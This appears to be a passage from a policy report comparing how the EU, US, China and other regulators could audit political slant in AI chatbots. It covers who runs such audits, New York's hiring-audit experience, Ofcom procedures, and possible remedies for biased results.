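The EU's Digital Services Act mainly regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated as "very large" because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess their systemic risks every year, including any actual or foreseeable negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

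The Act doesn't define civic discourse or mention neutrality. A search company could decide that slanted summaries before an election are a systemic risk and test for them, but it would choose the baseline, prompts and grader itself. The chatbot that flattered both supporters and opponents of a rent cap could pass one company's test and fail another's. Companies must also consider freedom of expression and media pluralism, so they can't simply remove every controversial answer.

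Independent auditors check compliance each year at the company's expense. They must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, must not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and must not accept a fee that depends on the result. Their opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is negative or positive with comments, the company has a month to respond to the auditors' recommendations. The company must later publish the risk assessment and audit report, though it can remove confidential material.

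These auditors examine whether the company has met its legal duties, not whether its chatbot is slanted. A company could receive a positive opinion for thoroughly assessing risks to civic discourse even if its chatbot still leaned to one side. To detect that slant, the auditor would have to question the company's tests and perhaps rerun them.

The Digital Services Act may be more useful for getting access to data. Researchers who meet its conditions, including independence from commercial interests, can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. They apply through a national regulator, and the company can ask for changes if the request would endanger security or trade secrets. A researcher could request data on how often a search engine's AI summaries cite particular news sites, or how many people saw summaries about a referendum. The Act also provides for access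 to publicly accessible data, but this doesn't include private conversations with a chatbot. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on the service in which it appears. Google's AI summaries are part of Google Search, which the Commission has designated, so Google has to include them in its assessment. The same is true of AI features in Microsoft's Bing, and in 2024 the Commission demanded information from Microsoft about whether those features could mislead voters. Grok is covered where it operates within X. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, but that case concerned illegal content such as sexualised images, not political slant.

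Stand-alone chatbots are harder to classify because the Act was written for services that store or find other people's material, and a chatbot writes its own. The case for treating a chatbot as a search engine is strongest when it searches the web and combines the results, which the preamble to the EU's AI Act describes as one way of providing a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it.

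If a designation covered only search, ChatGPT might fall under the strictest duties when it looks up news about a rent cap but not when it writes a speech against the cap from what it learned in training. Uneven help with speeches and letters is more likely in the second kind of task. Chatbots with fewer than 45 million EU users would be exempt from the yearly audit, even if they were popular in one country during an election.

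### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates models and AI systems directly. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish the training summary described in the previous section, with a later deadline for older models. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, with access to the model through an API or, if necessary, to its source code. It can also order a provider to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

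None of these powers comes with a duty to be politically neutral. Regulators could most plausibly address slant through the rules on "systemic risk". Providers of the most advanced models must test for such risks and reduce them, and the Act's preamble mentions negative effects on democratic processes. If a widely used model consistently gave one party's supporters worse help before an election, a regulator could argue that the harm was systemic.

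The definition makes that argument difficult because a systemic risk has to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Auditors have found political slant in small, old models as well as new ones, so it doesn't depend on such capabilities. A provider could reasonably reply that its model's slant is unrelated to its capabilities, though it could less easily deny that a popular model spreads the slant further.

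The EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, covers the related risk of "harmful manipulation", which is large-scale or targeted distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, for example through deception or personalised persuasion. It is one of four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always examine. A test for this risk would measure how well a model can manipulate people, which is a poor guide to the slant of its everyday answers, because a model could be balanced or slanted by default however persuasive it is. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models had a detectable effect on people's views only when told to argue a side.

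Two other provisions of the EU's AI Act have limited relevance to chatbot slant. The Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, but an answer that omits one side's arguments would rarely meet that test. It also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. This could cover a campaign's persuasion bot, but an all-purpose assistant is not intended for that use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems.

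The AI Act therefore gives regulators strong powers to inspect but little legal basis for acting on ordinary political slant. The Digital Services Act provides a better legal basis because it refers to civic discourse, but it covers only part of what chatbots do.

### China's question banks and pass rates

China has the most precise testing procedure of the three. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

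A technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, explained how to carry out the assessment. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 succeeded it and took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard is only recommended ("GB/T"), but providers have a strong reason to follow it because they need to register. It retained the main thresholds from the 2024 document:

| What the assessor checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
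|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the service refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
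| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The questions must cover 31 risks in five groups. Eight risks concern core socialist values and include subversion, separatism and damage to the national image. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest concern commercial violations, the rights of individuals and reliability in sensitive fields such as medicine. Providers must keep the main bank up to date, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each remaining risk. Assessors apply the 90% mark three times, once each with human reviewers, keyword searches and a classifier, using at least 1,000 questions each time.

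The two refusal tests are well designed as a pair. A service that refused everything political would pass the first test but fail the second, which includes questions it should answer about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The US memo has no equivalent, so a vendor could reduce visible bias by making its model refuse more often.

Anyone can also use the numbers to calculate how reliable the procedure is. To pass the first refusal test, a service must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions. A service that refuses 93% of such questions in the long run falls short of the 95% standard, but it would still pass about one time in ten by luck. With 1,000 questions, it would pass less than 1% of the time. A US contractor can't make this calculation for the federal neutrality rule, because the rule has no threshold.

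The Chinese standard's procedure is exact, but it checks whether answers contain material that the state prohibits, not whether a model treats opposing sides alike. On the most important political questions, only one side is acceptable. Of the two answers that Waight and colleagues recorded, the one calling China an autocracy would probably fail and the retrained model's denial would probably pass. By the definition used here, the test therefore rewards discursive bias on such questions.

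The provider can run the assessment itself or hire a testing firm. It submits the results to the regulator, which can test the service before allowing registration. If a provider breaks the rules, the regulator can warn it, order it to correct the fault or, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### Publicity, independence and room for dissent

Of the three, the EU makes the most information public about a company's compliance. Anyone can read a designated service's risk assessment and audit report, though companies may redact details that matter for slant. The law doesn't require these documents to include prompts or raw answers. US agencies publish their principles and contract clauses, but a vendor and an agency can keep the vendor's test results private. China publishes its standard, including the sample sizes and pass marks, but not the questions and answers behind a particular registration.

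Under all three systems, the company does much of the testing. The EU adds an audit by an outside firm, but the company chooses and pays that firm, and the Commission, which is a political body as well as a regulator, makes the final decision. In the United States, the agency that judges a vendor's neutrality answers to the president who issued the order. The FTC used to include commissioners from both parties, but Moriarty observes that it no longer has any from the minority party who could criticise its decisions or vouch for them. Still, a US contractor can challenge a termination, the FTC has to prove its case, and companies can take the Commission to the EU's courts. In China, the state decides both which political answers are acceptable and whether a service may operate, and a provider has no realistic way to contest the political categories.

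The rules also differ in how they would handle a chatbot that writes strong speeches for a rent cap and weak ones against it. The Department of Energy could demand a correction if it had bought the model under its new clause. The FTC could act under its proposed theory only if the company had deliberately steered the model and misled users about it. In the EU, the provider of a designated search service might have to treat the imbalance as a risk to civic discourse, but the provider of a stand-alone chatbot might not. The Chinese test would probably not detect the imbalance, because both speeches could be free of prohibited content.

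Opponents of the cap could publish those speeches in the United States or the EU, accuse the company of bias and dispute the government's own definition of neutrality. The 40 comments listed on the FTC's docket by late July, before most of the criticism arrived, were a small example of this. A Chinese critic could complain about a chatbot's advice on rents, but would take a serious risk by objecting to its answers on one-party rule.

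## Who runs the audit and who can contest it

Criticising an audit does little good if the people who ran it can ignore the criticism. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) explains what to audit, when and by which criteria, but leaves open who should do it and how to ensure that anyone acts on the findings. These questions are especially hard for audits of political slant, because nearly everyone who could run one has some stake in the result.

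| Body | Expertise | Who pays | Incentive | How others could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best | The company itself | A score it can advertise | It has no independence to lose |
| Paid audit firm | Testing and legal compliance | Usually the audited company | Keeping the client | The client can hire a gentler firm |
| University or civil-society group | Research methods, local politics | Grants, foundations, governments | Findings that attract attention | Funders' priorities, or staff who share one outlook |
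| Regulator | Law and procedure | Taxes or industry fees | Avoiding defeat in court and rows with ministers | Political appointments and lobbying |
| Panel from opposing parties | Spotting slant against their own side | Public money | Protecting their party | Party leaders choose the members |
| Citizens' panel | Ordinary users' judgement | Public money | Little personal stake | Whoever writes the briefing papers |

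### Developers and the firms they pay

A developer can test its model carefully and still miss bias in everyday use. Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, reviewed ten self-evaluations by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, looking at tests for social bias rather than political slant. Of the 23 tests they counted, 17 assumed to some extent that the user meant harm, or tried to provoke a biased answer. The companies largely left out everyday requests, such as a teacher asking for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one. In one such story, a model made John the star and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico, the struggling student.

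An outside firm is more independent, but the company that pays it can hire another one next year. Some firms also sell help complying with the rules they audit against. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino are the founder and the lead data scientist of the audit firm Eticas.ai. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they describe software they built to help employers comply with New York City's bias-audit law, and they advise other governments on writing similar laws. They know the practical problems well, but their firm would benefit from rules that its software can check.

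Changing who pays auditors can make their reports more truthful. In an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than those the plants chose and paid, and the plants they audited then polluted less. A regulator could fund audits of chatbots in the same way, through a levy on developers. Rechecking political slant would be harder than rechecking pollution readings, though, because honest auditors can disagree about whether a speech is slanted.

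### What happened when New York required bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of compulsory AI audits by paid firms. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, post a summary online and notify applicants. The law concerns discrimination, but its problems could easily recur in audits of political slant.

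The main statistic is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. The law also leaves many choices to the auditor, including how to access the tool and what evidence to collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

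For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its tool has enough influence on hiring to count. From outside, an employer with no such tool looks the same as one that commissioned an audit and hid a bad result. Some audit firms reported clients who hid bad results. Employers have an incentive to do so, since the maximum fine is $547,500 a year ($1,500 × 365) and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

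For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which covered 116 audits of hiring tools. Three firms had written more than half of the reports. Some audits used invented test data, including applicant scores from a random number generator, which can't be used to measure how a tool treats real people. One auditor gave "pass" verdicts even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. That doesn't prove the auditor was lenient, because employers may not have published the audits their tools failed.

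In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If the example above had included 50 more applicants of unstated sex, all of them women whom the tool rejected, the rate for women would be 40/150 and the impact ratio 0.53. If the tool had advanced all 50, the rate would be 90/150 and the ratio 1.2. Under assumptions this extreme, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. That figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest. The blank answers in the Swedish election study posed a similar risk.

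The city's enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also rang the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The agency hadn't consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

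A law on chatbot slant would probably fail in much the same way if it let companies decide which of their products are "political" and relied on complaints for enforcement. Chatbot users are even less likely to complain than job applicants, since they rarely see the answers given to people with opposing views.

### Democracy Reporting International's audit of pluralism

Companies can't fire a civil-society group for findings they dislike. In *An AI-Powered Audit*, Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit based in Berlin, tested whether chatbots present a range of political views. The group put contentious political, social and economic questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Falcon, Gemini and Llama in English, Colombian Spanish and Serbian. Language models graded the answers for pluralism, and people then reviewed the grades.

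Several of the leading models scored highly without special prompting, and the scores didn't differ significantly between languages. The models did worst on the role of the state, especially its use of force and its involvement in the economy. They also had trouble with cultural sensitivity and balancing the views they presented. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the grader models about how diverse an answer was.

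The choice of languages is a strength, since most of the audits described so far used English. The baseline is easier to dispute, because the group derived its definition of pluralism from human rights and, in its summary, counted it as a good sign that models could present perspectives "beyond the male/female binary". Some conservatives would call those answers slanted, so independence from the companies doesn't make an auditor acceptable to every side.

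Funding raises a similar problem. Germany's Foreign Office supported this audit, and the Mercator Foundation funded a later one on German elections, Weinmann and Allen's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*. Nothing suggests either funder influenced the findings, but a party that distrusts the German government has reason to doubt them. A group with different politics and funders could best answer that doubt by repeating the test. Democracy Reporting International says its method is easy to replicate.

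Civil-society groups also can't make a company respond. In 2024 the German group AlgorithmWatch wrote 817 prompts about three state elections and tested models from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. It sent the companies its findings on the two elections of September 1, but when it checked again before the third election on September 22, only Microsoft's answers had changed.

### How Ofcom handles complaints about impartiality

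A regulator can demand a response. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces "due impartiality" on television and radio. Impartiality means not favouring one side on matters of political controversy, and "due" means to the degree appropriate to the subject and the programme. Broadcasters don't have to give every view equal time, and can sometimes achieve balance over a series of linked programmes.

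Ofcom's *Procedures for investigating breaches of content standards for television and radio* (2017) sets out the stages below. The BBC's public services have separate procedures.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed or aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Anyone can complain, ideally to the broadcaster first | 20 working days after the broadcast |
| Initial assessment | Ofcom reviews the programme and decides whether the broadcaster has a case to answer | 15 working days |
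| First response | The broadcaster answers the complaint and can send evidence | 10 working days |
| Preliminary view | A senior executive makes a provisional finding, with advice from members of Ofcom's Content Board, and the broadcaster can respond again | 10 working days for the response |
| Final decision | Another senior executive decides, with advice from board members who had no part in the investigation | 50 working days for the whole investigation |

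The change of decision-maker is a valuable safeguard, since the person who oversaw an investigation may be reluctant to admit that it went wrong. The complainant has much less say than the broadcaster, because Ofcom acknowledges each complaint but doesn't normally correspond further, leaving the complainant unable to rebut the broadcaster's defence.

Real cases can take much longer than these targets. In February 2024, the channel GB News broadcast an hour-long programme in which an audience questioned the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. More than 500 people complained, according to *A fine old mess* (Stanley, 2026), and Ofcom delayed its decision on a penalty until October because of that year's general election. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) reports that the High Court upheld the £100,000 fine on December 4, 2026, almost three years after the broadcast.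 GB News had planned a similar programme with the Labour leader, and argued that Labour suspended its participation because of Ofcom's investigation. The judge replied that there was "no plan B" and that the channel should have made other arrangements. GB News is considering an appeal.

Others think Ofcom is too soft on the channel. Barnett (2026), in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, argues that the regulator misunderstands the law, and Mortimer (2026), in *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*, reports similar criticism from a former insider. Complaints from both directions don't prove that a regulator has found the right balance. Everyone in this dispute could at least watch the same programme, because broadcasters must keep recordings for 42 days for radio and at least 60 days for television. A chatbot has no single broadcast to replay,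 so a regulator would have to collect many answers instead of judging only the one in the complaint.

### Why the United States dropped the Fairness Doctrine

American broadcasters once had a similar duty. Under the Fairness Doctrine of 1949, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to include contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*, largely because the airwaves had room for only a limited number of stations.

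By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged the coverage of controversial issues it was meant to encourage. A station that aired a controversial programme risked complaints, legal costs, demands for free airtime and trouble renewing its licence, and could avoid these risks by airing fewer such programmes. Cable television and new stations had also weakened the argument that the scarcity of broadcast channels justified the doctrine. Congress voted to write the doctrine into law in 1987, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine that August.

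Democratic operatives had also used the fairness doctrine against their opponents in the 1960s, organising demands for reply time against right-wing radio programmes, partly to make those programmes too expensive to carry. Supporters of the doctrine answer that it exposed audiences to views they would not otherwise have heard, and blame its repeal for the rise of one-sided talk radio. Talk radio did grow quickly after 1987, but music listeners were also leaving AM radio for FM, so repeal doesn't fully explain the growth.

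The scarcity argument is weak for chatbots because a user can switch to a rival in seconds, although a few companies have most of the users. The risk that companies will avoid controversy is greater than it was with radio, because a station had to fill its schedule, while a chatbot can refuse every question about rent caps.

### Panels from opposing parties

A panel drawn from opposing parties could stop either side from writing the test to suit itself, but it could also deadlock. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, of which one party can hold at most three, and it needs four votes for most important decisions. An even split can leave a complaint permanently unresolved. A panel for chatbot audits could avoid this by letting each side publish objections but not block the test.

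Established parties also have interests in common. Two of them might agree on prompts that leave out a new party, or an issue on which both are unpopular. People who support neither party would have no one on the panel to object for them.

### Citizens and the baseline

In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) propose that panels of citizens chosen by lot, who owe nothing to party leaders, help choose the models that US government bodies buy. A panel that mirrors the relevant population would read the facts and competing arguments in a set of invented cases, such as a decision to go to war or a difficult lawsuit, then decide each case and explain its reasons. Models would get the same material, and the one whose decisions and reasoning came closest to the panel's would have a significant advantage in the purchase. Organisers would keep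 the cases secret until the test.

Under Frazier and Reddie's proposal, a new federal commission would run the process, and expert committees would write the cases. To protect the commission from a hostile administration, they would limit any party to a bare majority of its seats, stagger members' six-year terms and allow removal only for cause. They expect the panels to resist capture because members would be chosen by lottery, so nobody could pack them.

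Frazier and Reddie concede that in technical fields a score would be only as good as the committee that prepares the panel's briefing, and that their method rewards similarity to the public, not good judgement. On issues such as abortion, where the public has no single view, they would instead test whether a model represents each side's reasoning fairly.

A small panel can leave out a minority group entirely. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a randomly chosen panel of 12 has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of including none of its members. For a panel of 100, the chance is 0.6%. Organisers can reserve places for certain groups, but then they have to decide which ones.

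Researchers have also used language models to gather public input. Lazar and Manuali describe experiments in which models summarised people's comments, looked for statements that opposing groups could support, or drafted new ones. In one project, on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, participants proposed and rated rules, and GPT-4 then wrote statements meant to win wider support. Technology companies funded many of these projects, and some critics dismiss them as "democracy-washing". Lazar and Manuali set that charge aside but still conclude that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions. There is a further reason for caution in an audit, because if a slanted model summarised the panel's views, its slant could enter the baseline and then go undetected in the test.

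### Whether majorities should set the limits

The most serious objection to public input is that majorities can be wrong about which opinions deserve a hearing. In 1958, Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. A chatbot matched to public opinion that year would have treated a defence of such marriages as a fringe opinion. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule under which an auditor allows for k sides and gives a place to any group as large as 1/k of the population. This rule would also have excluded these supporters unless k was at least 25.

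Frazier and Reddie reply that their score would inform officials without binding them. An agency could decide that a model had good reason to depart from public opinion, as long as it did so openly. This answer is reasonable for a tool that helps officials with their work, but less convincing for chatbots that the public uses to explore ideas, because a published score could push every developer towards the same popular opinions.

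Citizens could instead judge whether the test is fair, without deciding which opinions a chatbot may express. They could choose topics, set weights and point out loaded wording, but a simple majority could still favour its own side. Suppose a panel of 100 has 55 supporters of a rent cap and 45 opponents, and 50 of the supporters but only 10 of the opponents consider a prompt fair. The prompt has 60% approval overall but only 22% among opponents, so a rule requiring a majority on each side would reject it. Such a rule protects the smaller of two known sides, but a group as small as the 4% in 1958 would still need a right to challenge the test from outside the panel.

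### A procedure that opponents can use

Critics of an audit need a chance to affect its result, whoever runs it. The procedure below combines Ofcom's stages with fixes for the faults found in New York. The deadlines are illustrative.

1. The auditor publishes the protocol, including the baseline, the topics and their weights, the number of answers, the grading rules and the size of gap that will count as slant. It also publishes a hash of any held-out prompts.
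2. Anyone can challenge the public prompts for 20 working days, and the auditor answers each distinct objection with reasons. Reviewers from opposing sides check the held-out prompts in confidence.
3. The auditor runs the test and stores every answer, with its date and the model's version, before telling the developer anything about the results.
4. The developer gets the provisional findings and has 10 working days to reply. It can point out errors but can't veto publication. People who challenged the prompts can respond to the developer's defence.
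5. Someone who took no part in the test decides whether the findings stand. The auditor then releases the prompts, answers, grades, code and replies in a public archive.
6. A rival team grades the stored answers again, which tests the grading, and collects new answers, which tests whether the finding still holds. The archive shows its results beside the original ones.
7. The auditor repeats the test after major updates, with some of the old prompts and some new ones.

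Organised campaigns could flood the second stage with objections, as such campaigns flooded radio stations with demands for airtime. The auditor should therefore group identical objections and judge them by their reasons rather than their number.

Some disputes will remain after this stage, and the auditor can show how much they affect the result. Suppose a chatbot favours supporters of the cap in 662 of 1,225 answers, or 54%. Critics object to 150 of the prompts, and the chatbot favoured supporters in 120 of the answers to them. Without those prompts, it favoured supporters in 542 of 1,075 answers, or 50.4%. Readers need both figures because the finding depends on the disputed prompts.

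Storing the answers before the developer sees the findings preserves the evidence if the developer makes a quick repair. The new prompts in the last stage test whether the repair works beyond the examples in the report. In a later election audit, Democracy Reporting International found that Gemini, which had refused questions about Germany's 2025 federal election, gave inaccurate answers about another election. The group saw this as further evidence that companies patch particular cases instead of fixing the general problem, though it noted that Google may have changed its policy.

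The archive addresses a problem that Gerchick and colleagues found in New York, where some employers replaced each old audit with the new one. They recommend a central, permanent collection in a standard format that software can read. Without one, a company could remove a bad result by updating a web page.

### What should follow a bad result

| Consequence | How it could help the public | Main danger |
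|---|---|---|
| Publication | Users, journalists and rivals can act on the finding | The company may ignore it |
| Label in the product | It reaches people who never read audits | It can be crude, mistaken or out of date |
| Loss of government contracts | Public money stops paying for a slanted tool | Officials may reward models that favour the government |
| Fine | The company loses money by leaving the slant in place | Its chatbot may refuse political questions |
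| Ordered change | It can correct the fault for every user | The state decides what an acceptable answer is |

People who favour strong remedies can point to AlgorithmWatch's experience, in which two of three companies changed nothing after a private warning. They can also argue that a slanted chatbot affects voters who never chose it for its politics, and that an election can't be rerun if an audit later finds the fault. A late fine does little for those voters, and the fine in the GB News case came almost three years after the broadcast.

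Opponents answer that a government could also use the power to punish slant against dissent. An order to rewrite answers is the most dangerous remedy, because officials would have to approve the new answers. Fines can have a similar effect without an order, as the FCC concluded about the Fairness Doctrine. Companies may already be cautious. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports on a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The board couldn't determine why chatbots answered as they did, but suggested that companies might have considered legal risks.

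Much of this disagreement concerns penalties for what a chatbot writes. Penalties for hiding test records or lying about a score are easier to defend, as are penalties for false advertising. They would have to cost companies more than disclosure does, or companies would withhold bad results, as some New York employers did.

Labels are a milder remedy, but a broad label can mislead. A chatbot labelled "left-leaning" may lean right on policing, and an update could make the label false within weeks. A dated notice could instead name an audit and give its specific finding, such as that the chatbot gave opponents of rent caps weaker help than supporters. This would be more accurate, and users could look up the evidence.

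Remedies also differ in how much damage a mistaken finding does. If auditors tested ten perfectly balanced models four times a year, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they would wrongly report slant about twice a year. An auditor can correct a published report within days, but a company may not easily recover a lost contract. If a penalty required two independent audits to reach the same finding, the chance of a false alarm would fall to at most 0.25% per test, which is about one false alarm every ten years. The two audits would need different prompts and graders, since a shared flaw could mislead both.
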